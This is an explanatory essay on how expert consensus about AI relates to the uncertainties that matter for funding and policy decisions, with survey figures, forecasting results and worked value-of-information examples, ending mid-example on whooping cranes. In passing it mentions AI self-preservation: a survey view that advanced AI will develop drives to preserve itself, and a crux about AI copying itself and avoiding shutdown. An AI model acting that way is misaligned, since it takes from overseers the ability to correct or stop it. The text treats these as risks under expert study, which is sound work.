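# Expert Consensus and the Uncertainties That Matter for Decisions About AI

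## What a consensus claim is and why it may mislead research priorities

Expert consensus on artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the claims that specialists broadly share about the technology, its risks and the research it needs. Governments and funders draw on it to decide which research to pay for, and several international groups publish documents meant to record it. Specialists also disagree a great deal about how fast AI will advance and how dangerous it will be. Basing research priorities on these disagreements can lead to quite different research than basing them on the shared claims.

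*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports both agreement and disagreement among 2,778 researchers surveyed in late 2023. Of those asked, 70% thought society should give more priority to AI safety research, meaning research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems. The researchers were split on what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, with about 35% choosing slower progress, 38% faster progress, and 27% the current speed. The same team published a journal version under the same title in 2025 (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues), and its abstract reports the agreement but not the split.

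Neither finding settles the decisions that funders and governments face. Suppose a foundation has ten million dollars for AI safety. It has already decided to fund safety research, so the 70% agreement doesn't help it choose between, say, studies of what happens inside a model and tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon. The agreement is also of little use to a government weighing a rule that would slow the training of large models, since the government could fund more safety research with or without the rule. The split over pace is much more relevant to that government, but 35 against 38 shows only that researchers have not settled the question, so the government has to decide on other grounds. The agreement probably helps most where someone still has to persuade a finance ministry that the field deserves money at all.

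### The basic terms

A *consensus claim* is a statement that someone presents as the view of all, or nearly all, of a defined group of experts. "AI safety research deserves more priority" becomes one when an author writes that AI researchers agree on it. Because the definition depends on how someone presents the statement, a consensus claim can overstate the agreement behind it. Authors also use very different thresholds for consensus. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, count a rating as consensus when 90% of answers on a five-point scale fall within one point of the median. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) lists as consensus both a 77% majority for the view that technical researchers should be concerned with catastrophic risks and a 51% majority for the view that advanced AI systems will develop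 drives to preserve themselves. The 70% above, which Grace and colleagues call broad agreement, also falls short of "nearly all".

*Expert elicitation* is any structured procedure for getting judgments from experts, often as probabilities. For example, Grace and colleagues asked experts how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and the median answer was 5%. In a *survey*, the simplest kind of elicitation, each expert answers once without seeing anyone else's answers. *Expert Survey* (2025), for instance, reports experts' ratings of 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. In a *Delphi study*, experts answer in several anonymous rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. Saeri and colleagues used this method to have 272 experts rate 24 AI risks.

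A *crux* is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's view on a larger dispute. One of the strongest cruxes in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* is whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group will find by 2030 that AI has dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The project brought together people who were worried about AI catastrophe and people who doubted it. A real demonstration would shift the doubters' views, which theoretical arguments had mostly failed to do. The worried participants would become somewhat less worried if AI progressed for years without such a finding.

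In *CruxBench*, a test of how well language models find cruxes, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) say a useful crux should be specific, resolvable and informative. For someone wondering whether a US recession is coming, they suggest asking whether investment in AI data centers will level off or shrink within six months. The question of whether the economy will "show signs of weakness" fails because it is too vague to resolve.

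A *decision-relevant uncertainty* is an open question whose answer could change which option a decision-maker should choose. For example, a government may have to decide whether to let developers publish the weights of a powerful model, the numbers that let anyone run and modify it. Publication may be acceptable if developers can remove dangerous biological knowledge so thoroughly that retraining won't restore it. If they can't, the government has a reason to forbid publication. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which was written to record agreement, includes methods for removing such knowledge among its priorities. Experts can agree that a question needs study while its answer is still open, so an agreed agenda can contain decision-relevant uncertainties.

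Cruxes are easy to confuse with decision-relevant uncertainties, but resolving a crux changes a belief, which may not change a choice. Someone whose probability of an AI catastrophe this century drops from 20% to 10% might still support exactly the same safety tests. Relevance also depends on who is deciding. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, point out that two decision-makers who accept the same forecasts may still reach different conclusions. For example, a government official and a venture capitalist may weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. A claim that a question is decision-relevant is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who is deciding and between which options.

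### Who relies on consensus claims

Governments both read and sponsor consensus documents. Singapore convened the experts behind *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) and its 2026 successor. The stated aims of the Singapore Conference on AI, which produced the first edition, are to show substantial consensus on which areas of technical research matter and to give policymakers, scientists and industry a foundation for discussion.

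The contributors to the 2026 edition also hope that it will inform research funding. The case for *Expert Survey* is that, without such guidance, funders may put their money into the most visible laboratories and the prevailing lines of research, crowding out less publicized work that would achieve more. That is a fair reason to ask many experts instead of a few famous ones.

Research agendas build on earlier consensus claims. The 2025 Singapore document drew on existing priorities from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, government institutes and academic groups, and the 2026 edition started from the 2025 one. A claim repeated from one agenda to the next can look better supported each time, even though nobody has tested it again.

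Much of this draws on the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for the world's governments. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which proposes a similar role for one of the main machine-learning conferences, cites the IPCC as proof that scientists who vehemently disagree can reach consensus through sustained effort. In *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, Hulme traces the IPCC's pursuit of agreement to a belief that effective policy first requires a shared body of knowledge. Some of the sharpest criticism of consensus also comes from people who watched the IPCC at work.

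### The argument in four premises

The case against building research agendas on consensus claims takes part of its material from those critics and part from decision theory. It runs:

1. Claims become consensus claims partly because their authors word them so that everyone can accept them.
2. What everyone accepts is usually compatible with every live option, that is, with every course of action the decision-maker is seriously considering.
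3. Research earns its cost by changing choices.
4. So research agendas should follow the questions that separate the options.

Negotiated documents illustrate the point about wording most clearly. Both Singapore editions were revised over several rounds of participants' feedback to synthesize "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". If a participant in such a process cannot accept a sentence, the drafters can cut it or loosen its wording until the participant no longer objects. After enough rounds, the only sentences left are those that no participant is determined to oppose.

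Loosening a claim to reach consensus can leave it too vague to be useful. In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Stix and Maas favor agreements on practical steps between people who have different reasons for supporting them, but warn that careless drafting produces statements like "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which have little effect on policy. Cutting material to reach consensus can leave a claim that is precise but omits what matters. Hulme recounts the climate scientist James Hansen's complaint about the sea-level projections in the IPCC's 2007 assessment, that the need for consensus had led the IPCC to discount new, still uncertain work on ice sheets. In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued more generally that policymakers need to understand the extreme possibilities that a consensus may exclude or downplay.

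Surveys involve no negotiation, since respondents answer a question that someone else has written. The writer can still make agreement easy. Grace and colleagues' examples of AI safety research ranged from making algorithms more interpretable to policy research on the public benefits of AI, so respondents with quite different projects in mind could all ask for more of it. The strongest objection to the idea that consensus favors bland claims is that some agreed claims are surprising. A majority of the same researchers gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

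A consensus claim can be true and carefully worded yet rule out none of the options that policymakers are considering. For example, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* cites an international scientific report for a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of open models by "marginal" risk, the risk that an open model adds to what is possible without it. Experts still disagree about how large the current marginal risk is. Officials who endorse the consensus can therefore still disagree about whether to allow or restrict publication, depending on how large they think the risk is. The consensus does rule out some bad arguments, such as counting every harm that an open model could contribute to without asking what people could have done anyway.

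The findings of Saeri and colleagues have a similar gap. Their experts, on average, expected all 24 risks to become less severe if organizations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against them. The researchers kept that description short to avoid anchoring people on numbers with no clear meaning, and they acknowledge that different experts may have pictured different policies. A minister can learn from this that mitigation should help, but not which mitigation to choose. When each expert chose the three risks that concerned them most, only 27% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

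Grace and colleagues' figures also suggest that support for more safety research is compatible with wanting either faster or slower progress. If 70% want more priority for safety research and 38% prefer faster progress, at least 8% must hold both views, provided the two questions had similar respondents. By the same calculation, at least 4% or 5% want both more safety research and slower progress. The real overlaps are probably much larger. However, decision-makers ignore some agreed claims in practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes many recent AI incidents as preventable with existing methods, so at least one realistic option, continuing without those methods, conflicts with what the experts accept.

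The claim about what research is worth comes from decision theory, in which learning something before a choice has value to the extent that it might lead to a better choice. If every possible answer would leave the decision-maker doing the same thing, the answer is worth nothing to that decision. In the Forecasting Research Institute project, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median skeptic put it at 0.12%. A study that settled this disagreement, one of the widest in the field, would be worth nothing to a regulator who would require outside testing of new models at either figure. The same study would be very valuable to a regulator who would halt the training of larger models at 20% but wouldn't consider it at 0.12%.

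Sarma and colleagues reason in much the same way about forecasts of artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They argue that decision-makers have underused forecasts, partly because a 20% chance of some event reveals little about whether a given action would change that chance. They also sort choices by how much the timing matters. In their view, investment in innovation should continue whatever one believes about timelines, while safety and security measures should respond to what AI systems turn out to be able to do. It follows that a better estimate of the arrival date would do little to help someone decide whether to keep investing in innovation, even if experts fiercely dispute that date. One objection is that research can also create new options, as well as help decision-makers choose among existing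 ones. For example, a method for removing dangerous knowledge from a model gives a government an option it didn't have before.

The last premise is actually a conclusion, and it implies that research agendas should be written differently. An author would list a decision-maker's options, ask what would have to be true for each to be the best one, and direct research money toward finding out which of those things is true. *Expert Survey* instead highlights the directions that experts most widely regard as both critical and likely to yield progress soon. An area that half the experts think essential and the other half think hopeless will tend to do badly on that measure, even if a funder's whole strategy depends on which half is right.

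Sarma and colleagues hold that "structured disagreement matters more than consensus", and that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theoretical models or values. Research may settle a dispute about facts, but it helps less when people want different things. Oppenheimer and colleagues thought governments needed a full exploration of uncertainty more than further consensus because the general credibility of climate science was by then established. Later writers who borrow the argument could easily miss that condition. Someone who doubts that AI safety research has reached that point could accept the whole argument about the IPCC and still want more consensus on AI.

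The step from the first three premises to the fourth also relies on the unstated assumption that research can answer the questions that separate the options, without using more resources than the answers are worth. Contested questions may be unanswerable in time, or irrelevant to the dispute they seem to drive. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants worked for eight weeks to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and shift their views. By their own estimates, one of the best questions they found would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. Much-discussed topics such as AI's near-term economic effects did not seem to be strong cruxes.

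## How agreement differs from certainty

Experts can agree about a question without knowing the answer. For example, a hundred doctors might all give a patient an even chance of surviving an operation. The *spread between experts* is how much their answers differ, which here is zero. The *uncertainty within an expert* is how unsure each one is, which here is as large as it can be. A reader who sees only a median or a majority can't work out either one.

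Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, measured both agreement and certainty in forecasts about AI. They send monthly surveys to 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organizations. On many questions, each expert gives a low, a middle and a high estimate, with a 25% chance that the truth is below the low estimate and a 25% chance that it is above the high one. The gap between the low and high estimates indicates how unsure that expert is, while the spread of middle estimates across the panel indicates how much the experts disagree.

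Experts can agree or disagree, and in either case they can be sure or unsure. The experts agreed, and were fairly sure, that by 2030 AI would assist with a larger share of US work hours than the 2% starting figure Murphy and colleagues had shown them. Three quarters of them gave middle estimates of 9% or more, and the typical low estimate was also 9%. The same experts were split and unsure about how large the share would be. Half of the middle estimates lay between 9% and 30%, and a typical expert's own low and high estimates were 9% and 28%, so the experts differed from one another about as much as each of them doubted their own answer.

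People can also agree while unsure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the worried participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe within a thousand years at 40% and the skeptics put it at 30%, although they gave very different estimates for this century.

The panel came closest to being both divided and confident when Murphy and colleagues asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, only one of which had been solved at the time. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

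Across all questions that let experts express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in forecasts to individual experts' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. So even if the experts learned which of them were right, about half of the uncertainty would probably remain. The split varies by question. When experts forecast how much of the revenue from new US drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI, disagreement accounted for 59% of the variation for 2030 and 52% for 2040.

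A headline such as "experts expect AGI in 2050" can hide a great deal of uncertainty. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert thinks it 80% likely that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive before 2100. If it does, the median expert's date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065.

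### Two panels with the same average

The calculation behind such percentages is easiest to follow for an event that either happens or doesn't. On a united panel, every expert gives the event a 30% chance. On a divided panel, half say 5% and half say 55%, which also averages 30%.

Count the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If its probability is p, its variance is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. Now suppose that someone picks an expert at random and adopts that expert's probability. The law of total variance splits the overall variance into two parts:

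total variance = average of the experts' own p(1 − p) + variance of p across the experts

| | United panel | Divided panel |
|---|---|---|
| Within experts | 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 | (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 2 = 0.1475 |
| Between experts | 0 | 0.25² = 0.0625 |
| Total | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The totals match because the total for an event of this kind depends only on the average probability. Someone who hears only that "experts put the chance at 30%" can't tell which panel gave that estimate.

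An investigator can ask the divided panel why its members disagree. People who say 5% and people who say 55% probably have different evidence or read the same evidence differently. Suppose one half of the panel is right, and each half is equally likely to be. Once the investigator finds out which, the remaining variance will be either 0.0475 or 0.2475, an average of 0.1475. The pooled forecast of 30% has a variance of 0.21, so the expected reduction is 0.0625, which is the part of the variance due to disagreement between the experts. If the 55% half is right, everyone ends up less sure than the pooled forecast suggested, so a successful investigation can increase uncertainty. Some disagreements will turn out to come from carelessness or from different readings of a badly worded question.

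When the experts on a panel agree, their estimates don't show the investigator whether some of them have evidence that the others lack. Asking for their reasons might still help. If half of the experts settled on 30% because of one alarming result and the other half because of a different one, pooling the two results should raise everyone's estimate. But nothing in their answers suggests that this has happened, and if all the experts do have the same evidence, the investigator has to find evidence that none of them has seen.

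The united panel need not be better informed, either. Its members may all have looked up the same historical average, while half of the divided panel may have run the decisive experiment. If a chairperson persuaded the divided panel to settle on 30%, the 0.0625 would move from the "between" row to the "within" row. The panel would look more united, but its total uncertainty would still be 0.21.

### How much evidence agreement supplies

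Agreement supports a claim only to the extent that experts would be less likely to agree if the claim were false. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, discusses Alvin Goldman's example of a group that blindly follows a guru. The followers' agreement is no better evidence than the guru's opinion alone, however many followers there are.

Most experts are neither blind followers nor completely independent. The correlation between their errors, r, measures where they fall. It concerns errors and not answers, since good experts will tend to give similar answers simply because they are right. If n experts make errors of the same typical size, and every pair of errors has correlation r, then averaging their answers is as precise as averaging

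n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent answers. With r = 0.3, 100 experts count for about 3.3. Ten experts already count for 2.7, and no number of further experts can raise the total above 1/r, which is 3.33. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed more generally that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. The value of each additional source can fall very quickly, as Clemen and Winkler also found.

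If the correlation between respondents' errors (r) were 0.3, the 2,778 researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey would provide as much information as 3.3 independent respondents. At r = 0.05, they would provide as much as about 20. Both values are only illustrations. Measuring the real correlation would take many questions with known answers, and it would probably differ by topic. A large sample mainly reduces the effect of individual respondents' quirks, and does very little about mistakes that the whole field shares. Once a survey has a few hundred machine-learning researchers, adding a handful of people with different training and sources may well improve it more than adding another thousand machine-learning researchers.

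How much a listener learns from a statement is a separate matter. Information theory measures it as −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability the listener gave the statement before hearing it. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. If a minister was already 95% sure that AI researchers would want more safety research, the news that they do carries 0.07 bits. A finding the minister had thought only 10% likely carries 3.3 bits. The same finding might carry almost no information for someone who works in the field.

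Neither the number of bits an answer carries nor the number of independent opinions behind it measures how useful it is to a decision. A coin toss carries far more information than the expected news about safety research, but it is worthless to a minister deciding whether to license AI laboratories. Engineers may be 95% sure that a safety filter works, so a passed test carries only 0.07 bits, but skipping the test would still be reckless if a failure would have stopped the launch. Similarly, a thousand independent experts could agree on how much electricity a data center used last year without helping the minister at all, while three good opinions might change a close decision.

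### When consensus indicates knowledge

Miller proposes that a consensus is likely to reflect knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it, which requires ruling out other explanations. The experts may be right by luck, like someone who reads the right time off a broken watch, or a shared prejudice may have misled them all. They may also be hiding their disagreements. Miller cites John Beatty's account of a 1956 report on atomic radiation from the US National Academy of Sciences, in which leading geneticists hid major disagreements about safe levels. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and thought the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty.

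Miller sets three conditions for ruling out such explanations: social calibration, apparent consilience of evidence, and social diversity. A consensus can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

Social calibration means that the experts share basic terms and standards of evidence, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. Surveys of AI researchers often do badly here, because respondents may interpret "AI safety research" or "AGI" differently. The Forecasting Research Institute does better by defining AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Shared standards of evidence are harder to establish. Two members of Murphy and colleagues' panel drew different conclusions from the same few years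 of progress since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. One saw nothing in it to justify expecting rapid progress over the next five years, while the other thought it had been immense and could lead to highly autonomous systems.

A consensus has apparent consilience when varied lines of evidence all seem to support it. The claim that AI has advanced quickly seems to have such support, since test scores, use at work and investment have all risen. Claims about how dangerous future systems will be probably have less varied support, because they depend more on argument. There is also a risk of counting one line of evidence several times. AI researchers tend to run the same public tests on the same few leading models, so a flawed test would lead everyone who relies on it to make the same error.

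To illustrate why social diversity matters, Miller imagines a consensus, supported by several kinds of study, that passive smoking doesn't raise the risk of lung cancer. If it then emerged that tobacco companies had paid for all the studies, the consensus would be suspect even if nobody could find a fault in any of them. Similarly, if several kinds of test indicated that a new AI model was safe, but its developer had paid for every one, the variety of methods would provide little reassurance.

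Murphy and colleagues' results are fairly reassuring about whether company money is driving experts' forecasts. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar answers, with differences that were rarely statistically significant, whereas the industry group should stand out if money were driving the forecasts. The median expert also expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies. But the panel consists of prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, and all four groups follow the same news about the same models, so they may differ more in who pays them than in what they know. According to Miller's later review, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Jacob Stegenga questions whether diversity is needed, because he thinks more rigorous methods of weighing evidence can serve the same purpose and that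 too much diversity interferes with them.

Miriam Solomon is more skeptical of consensus. As Miller recounts, Solomon argued in *Social Empiricism* (2001) that researchers should divide themselves among rival theories in proportion to each theory's empirical success, such as correct predictions or working technology. On this view, consensus is justified only in the rare case where one theory has all the success, and dissent is a normal part of good science. Solomon also thinks that many consensuses form by accident, when unrelated influences push people the same way.

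Miller gives the example of stomach ulcers, which scientists wrongly blamed on excess acid for about thirty years. In 1954 a prominent researcher had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused them. Physiologists believed the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies had little reason to promote a one-time cure over continual treatment. In 1984 Barry Marshall tried to overturn the consensus by infecting himself with the bacteria and curing himself with antibiotics. No single interest had produced the consensus, so anyone checking for one common bias would have found none. The same could happen in AI, where a company seeking investment and a charity warning of disaster both gain if people believe that very powerful systems are close.

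Several approaches to AI safety have had some success, so Solomon's rule favors keeping several of them going even if most experts prefer one. The rule is less helpful to an official who has to act next month. Miller reports Helen Longino's objection that an account of consensus should tell people whom to trust, and Solomon's doesn't. Alison Wylie adds that the social pressures that spoil debate would also spoil the division of researchers among theories.

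Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, defends trust in the scientific consensus on climate change by pointing to the theory behind it. She argues that the theory that humans are warming the planet has inductive support, has made successful predictions, has survived attempts to refute it, draws on different kinds of evidence, and explains what scientists observe. Miller objects that these reasons to believe the theory would be just as good if only a minority of scientists accepted it, so the consensus itself adds no reason to believe it. The objection seems logically right. However, laypeople usually can't judge the evidence directly, but they can check whether experts' past predictions came true. AI researchers have made some predictions that are specific enough to check.

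### How forecasts from 2022 turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took place between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists in a field such as AI, climate change or nuclear war, or superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* concludes that both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that they had assigned to what actually happened:

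| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

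The experts had given the Olympiad result a probability of about 9%, and the superforecasters about 2%. Both groups underestimated its likelihood, despite their different backgrounds. Someone in 2022 who distrusted the experts and consulted the superforecasters would have become even more confident that progress would be slow.

Four questions are too few to estimate r, especially since all four concern the same wave of language models. If those models improved faster than people expected, forecasters were bound to underestimate results on several tests at once. But Sarma and colleagues describe the same pattern in forecasts of test scores that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023, where AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress. Machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, while the superforecasters still guessed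 too low.

General caution about technology doesn't explain the tournament's errors, because both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually captured.

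The tournament also provides good evidence for asking many people. On the resolved questions, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. The median helped because combining forecasts reduces the errors that differ from person to person, but it leaves the shared ones, such as the low expectations for AI. Even the medians were no more accurate than extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

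Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress and sometimes underestimate it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for five tests with the results. The forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Forecasters guessed too high on a programming test (a forecast of 88% against a result of 80.9%) and too low on tests of cybersecurity (62% against 82%) and computer use (60% against 72.6%). These forecasts looked about one year ahead, and forecasting three years ahead is much harder.

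Accuracy on such questions does not identify whom to believe about the larger risks. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, from 80,000 Hours, reports that AI experts in the tournament put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The two groups barely converged after long debate, and the Forecasting Research Institute later ran a separate study to find out why. The superforecasters did worse on AI progress, but the groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and the institute found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk. The next group of questions resolves in 2030.

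## When an uncertainty matters to a decision: the value of information

A funder may not need to find out which experts are right about AI, because the answer may not change which project to back. Decision theorists measure how much an answer would help by the *value of information*, which is the expected gain from learning something before choosing, compared with choosing now.

In the university lecture *Value of Imperfect Information*, Doss-Gollin (2026) uses the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30%. Carrying it costs the equivalent of $5 in any weather, and walking in the rain without it costs $50. Someone with no forecast should carry it, because leaving it at home costs $15 on average. Someone who knew the weather would carry it only on wet days, at an average cost of $1.50, so a perfect forecast is worth $3.50. The forecast has value because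 it lets the person choose after learning about the weather instead of before.

### The formulas

The same comparison works for any number of options and unknowns:

value of learning everything = E[ maxₐ U(a, s) ] − maxₐ E[ U(a, s) ]

In this formula, a is an option, such as carrying the umbrella, and s is a complete account of how things might turn out, such as rain. U(a, s) is how good the result is, by the decision-maker's own standards, if they choose a and s is true. E is the average over every possible s, weighted by probability, and maxₐ is the value under the best option. In the term before the minus sign, the decision-maker learns s before choosing an option, while in the term after it they must choose a single option without knowing s.

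Nobody can learn everything, so it is usually more helpful to know the value of answering one question, X, while everything else stays unknown:

value of learning X alone = E[ maxₐ E[ U(a, s) | x ] ] − maxₐ E[ U(a, s) ]

Here x is the answer to X. E[ U(a, s) | x ] is the average result of option a given that answer, and the outermost E averages over the possible answers to X. Neither formula accounts for the cost of a real study or the chance that its answer is wrong.

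*Which uncertainty?* (Runge, Converse and Lyons, 2011) gives equivalent formulas and credits the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Raiffa and Schlaifer wanted to make the theory of utility and subjective probability usable in practical sampling problems, such as how many items from a batch a factory should test. They measured the value of information as a gain in utility. In 1966 the engineer Ronald Howard measured it as a price, the most a decision-maker would pay for the information. Howard also objected to judging an uncertainty's importance in bits, a measure that ignores consequences. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, the utility gain and the price are sure to rank sources of information in the same order only if the decision-maker's utility function is linear or exponential, which roughly means that their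 attitude to risk doesn't change as they get richer.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. He was answering the question of why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of the argument in Leonard Savage's 1954 work, a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

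In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow explain Good's proof with an analogy. A government that wants to maximize its citizens' total income could impose one tax system on the whole United States or give each state the system that works best there. The state-by-state plan can't do worse overall, because it does at least as well as the nationwide system in every state. In the proof, the possible answers to a question correspond to the states, and choosing after learning the answer corresponds to the state-by-state plan.

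The two tax plans tie when one system is best in every state, so an answer is worth nothing if one option is at least as good as all the others whatever the answer is.

Good's theorem also has conditions. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, point out that it can fail when the choice changes the probability of the things the decision-maker is unsure about. They also cite Jack Hirshleifer's 1971 finding that information can reduce welfare when other people respond to it. That could easily happen with AI. A government that published a study showing how close companies were to automating AI research might encourage them to race to do so first.

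### A funder with three options

Suppose a foundation can fund one of three projects. Project A develops safeguards for AI systems that do AI research. Project B trains more human safety researchers, which takes years to produce benefits. Project C develops a new safety technique.

How much good these projects do depends on two questions. Question X is whether AI will automate AI research by 2030. Half of the foundation's advisers say 80% and the other half say 20%, so their pooled estimate is 50%. Question Z is whether the new technique will scale, meaning that it will still work on much more capable systems. All the advisers say 50%. The answers to the two questions are independent, so each of the four combinations below has a probability of 25%. The units of benefit are arbitrary.

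| | X yes, Z yes | X yes, Z no | X no, Z yes | X no, Z no | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Project B | 40 | 40 | 70 | 70 | 55 |
| Project C | 130 | 10 | 130 | 10 | 70 |
| Best project | 130 | 100 | 130 | 70 | 107.5 |

With no further information, the foundation should choose C, which averages 70. If it learned that the answer to X was yes, it would switch to A and get 100. If the answer was no, it could still expect no more than 70. Learning X therefore gives it a 50% chance of gaining 30, which is worth 15.

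Learning Z is worth more. If the technique scales, the foundation stays with C, but if it doesn't, the foundation switches to A and gets an average of 60 instead of 10. That is a 50% chance of gaining 50, so learning Z is worth 25, even though the advisers disagree about X and agree about Z. Researchers would study the wrong question here if they chose the one the advisers disagree about most, or if they treated Z as settled because all the advisers give the same answer.

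Learning both answers is worth 37.5, since the foundation could then always choose the best project and average 107.5. This is less than the sum of their separate values, 15 for X and 25 for Z, because learning X is less useful once the foundation knows Z. If the technique scales, the foundation will choose C whatever happens to AI research, so X can change its choice only if the technique fails. Learning X after Z therefore adds only 12.5.

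The advisers are even more divided on a third question, which is whether the AI industry will keep growing quickly or shrink. If it keeps growing quickly, all three projects will do twice as much good, and if it shrinks, they will all do half as much. Project C will average either 140 or 35 and will be the best choice in both cases, so learning the answer is worth 0 to this decision, even if half of the advisers are certain of a boom and the other half are certain of a crash. The answer could matter a great deal to another decision, such as how much of its endowment the foundation should spend this year.

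### Why an undecided funder values the answer most

The advisers would value learning X less than the foundation does. The rows below vary the probability that AI will automate AI research by 2030 and keep the probability of Z at 50%.

| Probability of yes on X | Best choice now | Value of learning X | Value of learning Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | C, averaging 70 | 6 | 27 |
| 50% | C, averaging 70 | 15 | 25 |
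| 80% | A, averaging 84 | 10 | 23 |

An adviser who puts the chance of a yes at 80% would choose A. A no would let this adviser switch away from A and get 70 instead of 20, but the adviser sees only a 20% chance of that, so the answer is worth 10. An adviser who puts the chance of a yes at 20% would choose C and would switch to A only after a yes, gaining 30. This adviser also sees a 20% chance of switching, so the answer is worth 6. Both advisers expect the answer to confirm the choice they would make without it, while the undecided foundation sees an even chance that the answer will change its choice.

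The value of learning X is highest at a probability of 62.5%, where A and C are equally good and the answer is worth 18.75. *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* shows that, under quite general conditions, information is worth most to someone who is indifferent between the options and less to someone who strongly prefers one of them. Being indifferent between the options is different from being as unsure as possible about the question. Here, the answer is worth less at 50%, even though a 50% forecast is slightly more uncertain. Hilton (1981), in *The Determinants of Information Value*, similarly found that no feature of the decision or of the decision-maker consistently raises or lowers the value of information. So a funder probably can't rank questions by how uncertain they are without also considering the payoffs.

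Both camps would also rather learn Z than X, so they could sincerely agree on a joint research agenda that puts Z first and leaves out X, the question that divides them. In this example they would be right, which counts against the idea that agreed priorities are merely whatever nobody objects to. But the 80% camp also wants an answer to X so that it can persuade the foundation. That camp estimates that the foundation is about to settle for 70 when it could average 94 by waiting for the answer. The camp would therefore value the foundation's learning X at 24, more than twice what the answer is worth for the camp's own choice.

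### Whooping cranes that failed to breed

Runge and colleagues applied the formulas to a decision about the endangered whooping crane. Conservationists had been releasing captive-bred cranes in the eastern United States since 2001. The adults survived well but rarely reproduced. Through the spring of 2009, they had laid eggs in 41 nests, and only one chick had survived to leave the nest. The manager of the Wisconsin refuge where the cranes nested had to decide what to do without knowing why the nests failed.

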